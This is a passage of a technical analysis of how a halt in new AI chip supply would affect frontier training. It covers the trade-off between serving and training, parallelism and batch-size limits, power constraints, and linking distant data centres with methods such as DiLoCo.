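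That is too optimistic, since customers will not accept an answer below some minimum quality. If each answer needs at least m, and only compute beyond that minimum counts towards performance, the best level of training becomes

T = v / (v + w) × (B − n × m).

The developer first sets aside the minimum for all its customers and then divides what is left, so traffic now takes compute from training.

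Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute, the minimum for its present customers is 20, and v and w are in the ratio 5 to 3. It puts five-eighths of the remaining 80 units, or 50, into training and research, and uses the other 50 for serving. If demand then triples and no new chips arrive, the minimum rises to 60, which leaves 40 to divide. Training and research fall to 25 units, while serving rises to 75. Since those 75 units cover three times as many answers, each answer gets half as much compute as before.

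The outcome depends heavily on the minimum. If the minimum had been 34 units at the start, the tripled demand would need 102, which is more than the laboratory has. The laboratory would then have to turn customers away even if it stopped training completely.

In the main example, the largest training run could still grow. If the laboratory used 5 of its original 50 research units for final runs, in line with OpenAI's figures, it could raise that to 10 and keep 15 for experiments. Experiments would fall from 45 units to 15, which would somewhat slow the discovery of better algorithms. Because final runs take up so little of the total, a developer's willingness to cut experiments may affect the size of its largest run more than customer demand does.

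### Pressure from customers in 2026

Even before any cutoff, demand for AI was growing faster than chips could meet it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the number of tokens processed by Google, and by all providers together, was rising about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce tokens with a fixed model was rising 3.4-fold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, despite record investment.

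The shortage was worst for long requests. Epoch AI estimates that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second in response to short prompts, but only 500 million when each prompt contained 128,000 tokens. Coding agents often need prompts of that length because they keep a long record of the many steps they take. If every programmer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as some staff at Meta and Apple, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. These estimates are rough, and cheaper or smaller models could meet part of the demand.

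Rental prices support this. Between January and October 2026, the rental price of an H200 rose 160 percent, a B200 120 percent and an H100 35 percent, according to Ornn Data figures cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year, though aging chips normally get cheaper.

Price differences between chips suggest that renters were paying for memory as well as arithmetic. In early September an H100 cost $3.28 an hour, an H200 $4.56 and a B200 $6.75, according to a Korean news report, 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The H200 cost 39 percent more than the H100, which has the same peak arithmetic speed but less and slower memory. The B200, at 2.5 H100e, was the cheapest of the three per unit of peak arithmetic. One would expect these prices if the marginal customer wanted chips for inference.

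A single price is a rough guide to H100 rents. The chip had rented for only $2.69 an hour a month earlier, and in mid-October transactions averaged $2.74 while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those two mid-October prices, renting 100,000 H100s for a 100-day run costs between about $660 million and $850 million. A developer that already has the chips gives up a similar sum by not renting them out, and that sum grows as rents rise.

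### Would serving crowd out training?

Anthropic let the share of its compute used for serving fall to at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026, from at most 44 percent a year earlier, even though high prices should draw chips towards paying customers. In that half-year it earned nearly $7 for every dollar it spent on serving, and it reported that demand exceeded its available compute.

Competition is the most likely reason. A developer that stops improving its models can lose customers to one that keeps improving, so today's income is a poor guide to what training is worth. Research also lowers the cost of serving users. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost of a task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, through lower prices and better efficiency, while preserving its margins. With a fixed stock of chips, efficiency gains would be one of the few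 ways to serve more people, so even a company under pressure from customers would have a reason to protect its researchers' chips.

However, Anthropic made its choice while its compute spending was almost quadrupling in a year, so it could expand research fivefold and still more than double its spending on customers. After a cutoff, every chip added to one use would have to come from another. Investors might also be less willing to fund years of research if no larger generation of chips was coming. The accounts show that scarcity does not always deprive training of compute, but they come from a period when nobody had to cut one use to expand another.

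The US government could override the market, because the five hyperscalers are all American and it has legal authority over most of the stock. It could order them to set chips aside for a very large national training run, leaving fewer for their cloud customers and advertising systems. But the cutoff might be caused by a war, and a government at war could need the chips more urgently to run the models it already has.

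More efficient inference could free some compute for training and research. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* includes a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity for agentic inference, the long, many-step work that coding agents do, grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. If the laboratory in the example achieved the same gain, the minimum compute needed to serve its tripled demand would fall from 60 units to 33, and the best level of training and research would recover from 25 units to 42.

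A cutoff would probably slow these gains, because part of them comes from new hardware. Nvidia claims that its recent GB300 racks do up to 15 times as much agentic work per megawatt as H200 servers on one large model. That figure is a vendor's best case and is per unit of power, not per unit of compute, but newer racks do have much more memory bandwidth to share among their chips. Software could still provide gains. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model proposes several tokens for the large one to check together, which Epoch AI estimates raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. But most large providers probably use this method already, so they could not gain from adopting it again.

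Efficiency gains would not necessarily free chips for training either. As answers became cheaper in recent years, people requested so many more that total spending rose. With a fixed stock of chips, prices would have to keep demand within what the chips could serve. Epoch AI expects that in a shortage everyday users would move to smaller models, while the largest models would be used for work valuable enough to justify the price, such as coding.

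### Training beside live serving

Developers might avoid some of the trade-off between serving and training by training on chips that serving leaves idle. Customer traffic rises and falls, and Anthropic has cut quotas at peak hours and encouraged customers to work at other times. If serving occupied half of a laboratory's fleet and those chips were idle for a fifth of the day on average, the idle time would equal 10 percent of the fleet's total computing time. That is twice the share that OpenAI's final training runs appear to use. The idle fifth is a made-up figure for illustration, and the laboratory could use all of that time only if switching between serving and training had no overhead.

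*Not Every Sync Is Safe* (Twelftree, Lemphers and colleagues, 2026) measured one of those drawbacks. The researchers trained a small model of 135 million parameters on a server with eight B200s while the same server answered simulated requests. They used low-communication training, in which groups of chips train separately for many steps and only occasionally merge their results. Each merge occupied shared parts of the machine for about eight seconds, during which requests could slow down.

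When traffic was irregular and merges happened at random times, 6.54 percent of requests missed their time limit. A scheduler that forecast the next few seconds and made the same number of merges during lulls reduced this to 5.09 percent, without noticeably affecting how well the model trained. Under steady traffic, the team's main scheduler did no better than random timing, and under heavy load about 36 percent of requests were late whatever the schedule.

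The heavy load is closer to what a cutoff would produce, since customers would fill the quiet hours once chips became scarce. A frontier model also needs far more memory than the one in this experiment. Long conversations already strain the memory of serving machines, and SemiAnalysis describes operators moving part of each conversation's stored data to slower memory and disks to make room. A large training job would compete for the same chips' memory. Generating answers for reinforcement learning fits more easily into spare hours, because it can use the copy of the model that is already loaded and stop whenever customers return.

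## How large one tightly connected cluster can become

A developer who uses ten times as many chips for a run gets ten times the training compute only if each chip stays as busy as before. In the formula C = S × s × p × u × t, the share s must rise without lowering the utilisation u. Utilisation tends to fall because the chips must exchange results throughout the run, and each extra chip leaves less arithmetic for the others to do between exchanges.

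A language model learns through a series of updates. In each one, the chips run a batch of text through the model, work out how every parameter (weight) should change to improve its predictions, and apply the changes. The list of proposed changes is the *gradient*. Each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, so updates must happen in sequence. Within an update, the computation must go through the model's layers in order, first forwards and then backwards. Chips can do the rest of the work in parallel.

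### Three ways to split a run

In *data parallelism*, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, process their own part of the batch, and combine their gradients once per update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that each copy must receive about two numbers per parameter in each update, almost regardless of how many copies there are. Cutting the text each copy processes to a tenth therefore doesn't reduce the data it exchanges.

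*Tensor parallelism* splits the weight matrices, the grids of numbers by which each layer multiplies its input, across several chips. Each chip does part of each multiplication, and the chips have to combine their results after every one or two. A model with 100 layers therefore needs hundreds of exchanges each time text passes through the model and back. For this reason, developers mostly confine tensor parallelism to chips with very fast links, such as Nvidia's NVLink, which joins the eight H100s in a server.

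*Pipeline parallelism* gives different layers to different chips, like stations on an assembly line. A chip sends its output onwards only where its layers end, so there is little traffic, but the last chips have nothing to do until the first text reaches them. If the pipeline has P stages and the developer cuts the batch into m pieces, the idle share of the time is

(P − 1) / (P − 1 + m).

With eight stages, the chips are idle 47 percent of the time if there are eight pieces and 10 percent of the time if there are 64. Newer schedules can eliminate the idle time, but they still need about twice as many pieces as stages.

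Many recent models are also *sparse*, meaning that their layers contain several sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only some of them. Developers can place the experts on different chips, which adds a fourth way to split the work.

Large runs combine these methods. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* reports that the developers of Falcon-180B used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism, or 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips. Combining the methods requires less communication than using any one alone, because the cluster size is the product of the three numbers, while the total traffic is only the sum of the traffic from each method.

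### Bandwidth and latency

Memory speed can limit training, just as it limits serving. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory, so it has to use each number many times to stay busy. That requires large matrices, with about 900 rows and columns if they are square. Spreading the same work over more chips cuts the matrices into smaller pieces, and eventually the chips spend much of their time waiting for memory.

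The network between chips can also run short of bandwidth, the amount of data it can carry per second. Adding chips still helps then, but less than before. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips in this case, so ten times as many chips would do 4.6 to 5.6 times as much work.

Latency, the delay before even a tiny message or calculation is complete, sets a harder limit. A message between servers takes about a microsecond, and the smallest matrix multiplication on an A100 takes about 4.5. Allowing 9 microseconds for each multiplication and the exchange that follows it, a model with 100 layers and two multiplications per layer in each direction needs at least

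4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

per update. A run that reached this minimum would gain nothing from more chips. In 2024 large runs were far from it, since a single multiplication typically took 1 to 10 milliseconds.

### The critical batch size

Putting more text into each batch gives every chip more to do between exchanges. It also improves the gradient, which is an estimate based on a sample of text. Beyond a certain point, though, the estimate is already good enough, and more text adds little. In a formula that goes back to work by McCandlish and colleagues in 2018, the text needed to reach a given quality is

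D = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit),

where B is the batch size, D_min is the least text that would do, and B_crit is the *critical batch size*. At the critical size, a run needs twice the minimum amount of text and twice the minimum number of updates. At ten times that size, it needs 11 times the minimum text, but the number of updates falls only from 2 to 1.1 times the minimum. Data parallelism beyond the critical size therefore mostly wastes compute.

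Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, measured how this size changes as runs grow. They trained about 400 models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, varying the batch size and the amount of text. In tokens, their result is approximately

B_crit ≈ 96 × D_min^0.462.

The critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training text, and model size has no effect by itself. Ten times as much text allows a batch 2.9 times as large. But developers usually divide extra compute about evenly between a larger model and more text, so ten times the compute means only about 3.2 times the text and a batch 1.7 times as large.

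Other evidence agrees with the general pattern. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues independently found an exponent of 0.47 using different data and a different training method. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that the effect of batch size on the number of updates depends on the amount of text and hardly at all on model size. In an older experiment that Bergsma and colleagues cite, researchers training the language model BERT on 85 billion tokens saw no further speed-up when they doubled the batch from about 8 million to 17 million tokens. The fitted law predicts a critical batch size of about 12 million tokens for that run.

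The exact numbers are less certain. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested batches of up to 2 million tokens in runs on 10.4 billion tokens. By the formula, the largest batch was about half the critical size and should have wasted a third of the text. Yet the model's final prediction error was within 0.004 of the errors with smaller batches, a much smaller difference than the formula implies. The critical size may therefore depend on the training method. A frontier run is also far outside the range that Bergsma's team tested, since their largest dataset had about 550 billion tokens and the example below uses 40 trillion.

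### Updates and seconds in one run

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 trillion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, following the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about six operations for each parameter on each token, so the run needs 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the estimate for Grok 4. On 100,000 H100e at 35 percent utilisation, the arithmetic takes 79 days. With 20 million tokens in each batch, the run needs 2 million updates, which leaves 3.4 seconds per update.

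The table shows what happens with ten times as many chips.

| Run | H100e | Tokens per batch | Updates | Days | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100,000 | 20 million | 2.0 million | 79 | 3.4 |
| Same run, more chips | 1 million | 20 million | 2.0 million | 8 | 0.34 |
| Tenfold compute, same batch | 1 million | 20 million | 6.3 million | 79 | 1.1 |
| Tenfold compute, larger batch | 1 million | 34 million | 3.7 million | 79 | 1.8 |

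These times leave out communication. If each copy of the model occupies 500 chips, every chip must receive about 8 billion numbers per update to combine the gradients. At 16-bit precision that is 16 gigabytes, which takes 0.32 seconds over a link carrying 50 gigabytes a second. If the chips cannot calculate during the exchange, it takes up 9 percent of the original run. With ten times the chips, the exchange still takes 0.32 seconds, but the arithmetic takes only 0.34 seconds. The chips are now idle almost half the time, and the run is 5.7 times as fast instead of ten times.

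The developer could also enlarge the batch tenfold, to 200 million tokens, and get back the original 3.4 seconds of arithmetic per update. But the critical batch size for this run is about 190 million tokens, if the formula holds at that scale. The run would therefore need almost twice as much text to reach the same quality, so it would finish only about five times sooner.

Developers who gather more chips usually want a larger run, which is easier to spread across them. In the last two rows, the model has 6.3 trillion parameters, so each copy can occupy about 1,600 chips, and the exchange again takes 0.32 seconds. The exchange takes up 23 percent of the time if the batch stays the same and 15 percent if the batch grows with the critical size. Real systems can do some of the exchange while they calculate, but they also have tensor and pipeline traffic, which the example leaves out.

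### How large a run the hardware of 2024 allowed

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put these constraints into a computer model. Given an amount of training compute, it derives the AI model's size, depth and batch size from assumed scaling rules. It then searches the possible ways of splitting the work for the smallest cluster that can finish training in three months. They define the end of efficient scaling as the point where utilisation falls below 80 percent of what a single chip can sustain. The table gives the training compute, in FLOP, at which this happens for sparse models and for *dense* ones, which use all their parameters for every token.

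| Hardware | Dense models | Sparse models |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^27 |
| A100 | 3 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^29 |
| H100 | 2 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 |
| H100 with a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^28 |
| H100 with NVLink between all chips | 4 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^29 |
| H100 with both improvements | 5 × 10^31 | 1 × 10^32 |

The H100 reaches its limit slightly earlier than the older A100 because its arithmetic speed improved more than its bandwidth. The last three rows describe hypothetical hardware. Either faster links or lower latency alone would raise the limit for dense models by a factor of 5 to 20, but both together would raise it more than a thousandfold.

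Latency imposes a separate limit that adding more H100s cannot remove. At 3.6 milliseconds per update, a three-month run has time for about 2.2 billion updates. With 4 million tokens per batch, the run could process 8.6 × 10^15 tokens, enough to train a model with 430 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. This would use about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. In a broader study of growth up to 2030, Epoch AI put this limit between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP.

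All these estimates are very sensitive to their inputs. In a simplified version of the model, the largest efficient run is proportional to

(batch size × duration / number of layers)².

Tripling either the batch size or the length of the run raises the threshold ninefold. The two researchers consider the simplified formula accurate only to within a factor of 10 or 100. Their full model gives results that are too optimistic because it leaves out chip failures and assumes that experts in sparse models always receive equal shares of the work. They also had little evidence for how depth should grow with model size, or for their assumption that sparse models can use larger batches.

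The threshold depends most on how fast the batch size grows. The main estimate assumes that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, so ten times the compute allows a batch 1.5 times as large. When Epoch AI substituted the faster growth measured by Zhang and colleagues, the threshold rose from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. Bergsma and colleagues later measured almost the same growth rate as Zhang's group, which favours the higher figure. Still faster growth, based on a rule from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, would raise the threshold to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic.

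Hardware has also changed since 2024. NVLink now connects the 72 Blackwell chips in a rack, up from eight H100s. Larger groups allow more tensor parallelism, which should raise the threshold. But each Blackwell, at 2.5 H100e, also needs more data per second, so the threshold could rise by much less than the ninefold increase in group size.

### What the limits mean for a fixed stock

A training run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would be 40 times as large as Grok 4's, an increase that would take 2.3 years at the old trend. A developer would need about 3.7 million H100e to finish it in three months at 35 percent utilisation. That is more than twice the size of Colossus 2, but only about 9 percent of the 39 million H100e that the world probably had in late 2026.

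If all 39 million worked on one run for three months at the same utilisation, they could perform about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. This is one-hundredth of the latency limit, so latency would not constrain a run after a cutoff in the near future. It is also well below the 3 × 10^30 FLOP threshold that follows from the newer batch-size measurements.

Even if the lower threshold is right, most of the stock would still be useful. Under the cube-root and fourth-root rules, going from 3.7 million to 39 million chips would raise the run's compute about five- or sixfold instead of 10.6-fold. The largest possible run would be around 10^29 FLOP, half what perfect scaling would allow, a difference of about five months of trend growth. This calculation treats the chips as one uniform cluster, but they are actually spread across many buildings, often joined by much slower long-distance links.

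### Why reinforcement learning reaches the limits later

In pretraining, all the chips process one batch for a few seconds and then have to combine their results into a single update to the model. In reinforcement learning, the chips can do more of their work independently, because the model attempts many problems many times, and chips generating one answer don't need to exchange data with chips generating another.

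Suppose each update draws on 1,000 problems with 64 attempts each, and an attempt averages 30,000 tokens. The attempts total 1.9 billion tokens, about 100 times as many as a batch in the original pretraining run above. If a round takes ten minutes and the model's weights fill 500 gigabytes, each group of chips needs less than one gigabyte of new weights per second, which a single 50-gigabyte-per-second link can easily carry. If the developer makes only one update per round, the chips that adjust the weights also process far more tokens between gradient exchanges.

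The attempts can take a long time, however, because a model writes each answer one token at a time. At 100 tokens a second, an attempt of 30,000 tokens takes five minutes and one of 300,000 takes 50 minutes, no matter how many chips the developer has. To avoid waiting for the slowest attempts, the developer can start new ones with slightly outdated weights, but this may make learning less efficient. The developer could also use more chips to make more attempts at each problem, but the model probably learns less from the hundredth attempt than from the tenth. Reinforcement learning would then have its own critical batch size, measured in attempts per update.

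## Power and the linking of distant data centres

Accelerators that are already running have a power supply, so a cutoff would not leave their owners short of electricity. Power would still limit how many chips a developer could gather in one place, because very few sites can draw a gigawatt (GW). A run too large for one site would have to use chips at several and send gradients between them over cables.

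### How much power the chips use

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State. It multiplies each chip's rated power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to account for servers, networking and cooling. The total is equivalent to 1.5 kW for each of 20 million H100e.

By this method a B200 uses only 1.2 kilowatts per H100e, so the 39 million H100e of late 2026 would need a little over 50 GW if most of the additions were Blackwells. An estimate from data centre capacity is similar. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the 86 sites it tracked in September 2026 held about 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's longer list of 99 sites has a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, including cooling. If those sites also hold about 44 percent of the compute, the world's total capacity is 46 GW.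 Actual consumption is lower, since these data centres typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity.

The table lists the five sites with the most computing power. IT power is the capacity available to the computing hardware, without cooling.

| Site | IT power (MW) | Millions of H100e | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1.48 | 840 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1.02 | 810 |
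| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 0.82 | 1,270 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 | 0.77 | 880 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 0.77 | 830 |

Together they hold 4.9 million H100e, about an eighth of the stock. The power figures are rough. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2 at only 946 MW and notes that about 80 percent of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

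The record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing power has doubled every seven. This implies that computing power per watt at the record sites has risen about 1.4-fold a year. If the supply of new chips ended, much of that gain would stop, and a site could add computing power little faster than it added electricity.

### Moving chips or linking sites

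A developer that put half of the stock, about 20 million H100e, on one campus would need around 25 GW there. The largest power plant in the United States can generate about 7 GW (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). The largest site that Epoch AI expects by 2028, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, would have 2.3 GW of IT power. If it were filled with Blackwells from other sites, it could hold about 2.7 million H100e. That is 1.8 times as many as Colossus 2, an increase equal to about four months of growth at the old trend.

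Going further would require new buildings and power connections. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates that construction costs about $12 million per megawatt of IT capacity, and that US requests for grid connections above 200 MW take more than 55 months to process. Gas turbines on site are faster, and xAI started up a 140 MW data centre in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky. However, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre that would generate more than a gigawatt off the grid. Moving chips would also take them out of service for a time, and some would break on the way.

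Linking sites avoids these costs because the buildings, cooling and power connections already exist. The developer needs only a network fast enough that the chips do not spend much of their time waiting for one another.

### A ten-gigawatt run across 23 sites

Epoch AI's study examines how fast that network must be for a hypothetical training run drawing 10 GW. It addresses a growing industry short of power, so it places new data centres beside 23 existing gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW to spare. A 4,800 km fibre-optic ring connects them.

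A rack of 72 Blackwell chips needs about 196 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, so 10 gigawatts supports about 51,000 racks. Those racks hold 3.7 million chips, equivalent to 9.2 million H100s, or nearly a quarter of the stock in late 2026. At 30 percent utilisation, they would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. That is 100 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4, an increase that would take almost three years at the old trend.

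The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI chose pure pretraining because it is the harder test. A real run would probably spend much of its compute on reinforcement learning, which is easier to spread across sites.

The sites use data parallelism, each with a full copy of the model, and have to combine their gradients once per update. The time available for this depends on the critical batch size. Extrapolating the formula of Bergsma and colleagues gives 1.1 billion tokens, so the run needs

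2,000 trillion / 1.1 billion ≈ 1.8 million updates,

and 100 days leave about 4.8 seconds for each. Epoch AI allows the exchange to add at most 5 percent to that time, or just under 250 milliseconds.

To combine the gradients, the sites cut them into 23 pieces and pass the pieces around the ring in both directions, adding their own contributions as they go. When the process ends, every site has the complete sum, and each link has carried about as much data as one copy of the gradient. At 16 bits per parameter, that is 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). The exchange time has two main parts:

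- **Distance:** a signal in glass fibre takes 5 microseconds per kilometre, or 24 milliseconds for the whole ring. Switches add about 28 microseconds at each site.
- **Volume:** sending 1.15 petabits at 6 petabits per second takes about 190 milliseconds.

The total is about 220 milliseconds. If the chips could do no arithmetic during the exchange, the run would take up to five days longer than at a single site. In practice, they could send the gradients of some layers while still calculating others, which would reduce the delay.

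Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. A network with that capacity would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for the switches. The data centres would cost far more, at about $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the racks.

That price covers fibre and switches but not the optical modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. With 800 gigabits per second on each channel, a 6-petabit link needs 7,500 modules at each end, or 345,000 for the ring. At an assumed $5,000 each, they would add $1.7 billion, four times the cost of everything else in the network. Even so, the whole network would cost less than 3 percent as much as the buildings.

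The batch size is a more serious uncertainty, because the 10 GW run would use more than 3,600 times as much text as the largest dataset that Bergsma's team tested. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, used batches of at most 63 million tokens. With batches of that size, the run would need 32 million updates of 0.27 seconds each, and a 220-millisecond exchange with each update could lengthen the run by about 80 percent.

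Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses while they can get them. A long network adds points of failure, makes it harder to save and restart a run, and requires permits from many authorities. A single campus can also run any future training method that needs heavy communication. But this preference depends on a company being able to keep filling larger campuses with new chips, which it could not do after a cutoff.

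### What developers have already done

Developers have already split training between buildings, though on a much smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several data-centre buildings close to each other, according to Epoch AI. Epoch infers from the likely size of the run that it used 2 to 20 groups of 8,960 TPUs, probably in two to four buildings. The buildings may all have been on one campus in New Albany, Ohio.

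Nvidia tested the method over a longer distance, training a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centres 1,000 km apart. A signal takes 5 milliseconds to travel that far, so distance alone adds little delay. But that model's gradient is less than 1/200 the size of the gradient in the 10 GW run, and two sites are much easier to coordinate than 23.

Microsoft is building a network to connect large AI data centres in different regions, including its Fairwater sites, so that they can work on the same training run. Fairwater Wisconsin had about 450,000 H100 equivalents in spring 2026, by Epoch AI's count. With the 770,000 in Atlanta, a run across both sites could use about 1.2 million, still fewer than Colossus 2 has. Microsoft's plan shows that a large company considers training across distant sites worth paying for, but the two sites would have to grow, or others join them, before the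 network could support a larger run than the biggest single site.

### Linking the sites that exist

After a cutoff, a developer would have to use the sites and chips already in place. The table applies the 10 GW run's assumptions of 100 days and 30 percent utilisation to different groups of sites. It ignores the time lost when sites exchange data.

| Sites used | Millions of H100e | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 |
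|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.5 | 8 × 10^27 | 15 |
| The five largest | 4.9 | 2.5 × 10^28 | 50 |
| The 86 tracked in September 2026 | 17 | 9 × 10^28 | 180 |

Linking the five largest sites would give 3.3 times the compute of Colossus 2, or about nine months of trend growth. The sites are in Tennessee, Texas, Indiana, Ohio and Georgia. A ring of straight lines through them would be about 4,200 km long, slightly shorter than the ring in the 10 GW run. However, the sites belong to five different companies, four of which compete directly in building AI models or renting out the computers to run them.

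The sites also use different chips. New Carlisle runs Amazon's Trainium, while Colossus 2 and Abilene run Nvidia chips. Data parallelism can allow for this by giving each site a share of the batch proportional to its speed, so that all finish together. The harder problems of running one model on several kinds of chip arise within each site as well as between sites.

Small sites cause a different problem, because each must hold the whole model and pass on the whole gradient, however little of the batch it processes. Training commonly takes at least 12 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weights and the optimiser's running averages. A model with 72 trillion parameters would fill the memory of about 11,000 H100s. Sending 6 petabits per second to each of two neighbours would take the full network capacity of 30,000 H100s, at 400 gigabits per second per H100. A smaller site would slow the entire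 ring, so the developer might do better to leave it out or use it to generate answers for reinforcement learning.

A cutoff would also apply to some network equipment. Broadcom's Tomahawk 5, the switch in the 10 GW calculation, is a 5-nanometre chip. Recent long-distance optical modules contain signal processors that are generally made with advanced processes too. The fibre and lasers do not depend on these processes.

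Existing data centres could supply the switches. The ring needs about 5,400 switches, and the external network ports of its 51,000 racks would fill at least 29,000 switches of the same type. Moving some of those to the ring would reduce bandwidth inside the sites but would not stop the run.

The optical modules would be scarcer. Most modules used inside data centres reach no more than a few kilometres, while neighbouring sites on the ring are about 200 km apart. A developer could order long-distance modules before the cutoff or buy them from telecommunications companies, but 345,000 would be hard to find after production had stopped. Sending less data might be easier.

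### DiLoCo

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, reduces the data by making exchanges less frequent. Several groups of chips start with identical copies of a model. Each group trains its copy on different text for many updates, called inner steps, using an ordinary optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. The copies gradually drift apart. After H steps, the groups compare their weights with the ones they started from and average the differences:

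Δ = average over all groups of (starting weights − group's new weights)

A second, "outer" optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient. In its simplest form it sets

next weights = starting weights − η × Δ,

where η is the outer learning rate. If η is 1, this just averages the copies. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries part of the movement from earlier rounds into the current one. Every group then receives the new weights and starts again.

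Data centres that exchange updates once every 100 training steps, instead of at every step, send about a hundredth as much data. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation of training a 405-billion-parameter model. To spend half of the training time computing, ordinary data parallelism needed a link of 126.5 gigabits per second, while training with 100 steps between exchanges needed 2 gigabits per second.

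Training in separate groups no longer exactly matches training on one cluster, so the model may turn out worse. To measure this, Charles and colleagues trained models of nine sizes with both methods, using the same amount of text for each comparison and 30 steps between exchanges. The table shows how much DiLoCo changed the loss, which is the model's average prediction error, so a positive number means a worse model.

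| Parameters | Two groups | Four groups | Eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | – |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

The loss rises with the number of groups, but the penalty shrinks as models grow, at least up to 2.4 billion parameters. The evidence is weaker beyond that size. Curves fitted to the smaller models imply that training with four groups should reach a lower loss than ordinary training from around 4 billion parameters, but in the runs its loss was still slightly higher at both 4 and 10 billion. The researchers predicted the settings for these two sizes instead of searching for the best ones, which may partly explain the worse results.

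Part of DiLoCo's good results comes from the outer optimiser. DiLoCo beat ordinary training at every size even with only one group, where it saves no communication. A developer with a single large cluster could use the same improvement, so the penalty for splitting up a run is somewhat larger than the table suggests.

Small differences in loss can represent a lot of compute. From the same measurements, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that going from one group to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the cost grows by that factor with every eightfold increase in groups, it is roughly

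M^0.2

for M groups. Five sites would lose a factor of about 1.4, and 23 sites about 1.8. The 10 GW run would then be worth 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP instead of 5 × 10^28, a loss of about four and a half months of trend growth. This is a long extrapolation, since a 72-trillion-parameter model is 7,200 times the size of the largest one in the experiments.

In return, the network could be far smaller. With 100 steps between exchanges, the sites in the 10 GW run would synchronise every eight minutes. If communication again took 5 percent of the time, they would have 24 seconds to send 1.15 petabits, which requires about 48 terabits per second. Each link would need 60 optical modules at each end instead of 7,500. The traffic on each link would use less than a quarter of the MAREA cable's capacity, so sites in Europe could also join.

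### Streaming DiLoCo

Plain DiLoCo still sends all of its data in one burst, and the chips wait until it arrives. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) made three changes. It divided the model into fragments of three layers and exchanged them at different times, which lowered the peak bandwidth. It let each group continue training while a fragment was in transit, then blended the result into the group's current weights. It also cut the precision of the exchanged numbers to 4 bits, with no measurable loss of quality.

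In the longest test of Streaming DiLoCo, two groups of chips trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens. The groups exchanged 4,418 terabytes using ordinary data parallelism and 11 terabytes using Streaming DiLoCo, and both methods reached a loss of 2.45. The researchers calculated that over a link of 1 gigabit per second, the run would take 1,097 hours with ordinary data parallelism and 8.75 hours with Streaming DiLoCo. Over a link with unlimited bandwidth, either method would take 6.75 hours.

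Delaying updates by up to 10 steps did little harm in these experiments, raising the loss by less than 0.2 percent. However, the changes may not work well separately. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tried the overlap without the fragments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and training broke down after about 500 or 900 steps, depending on the settings. According to the paper, exchanging only part of the model at a time keeps the late updates from destabilising the rest.

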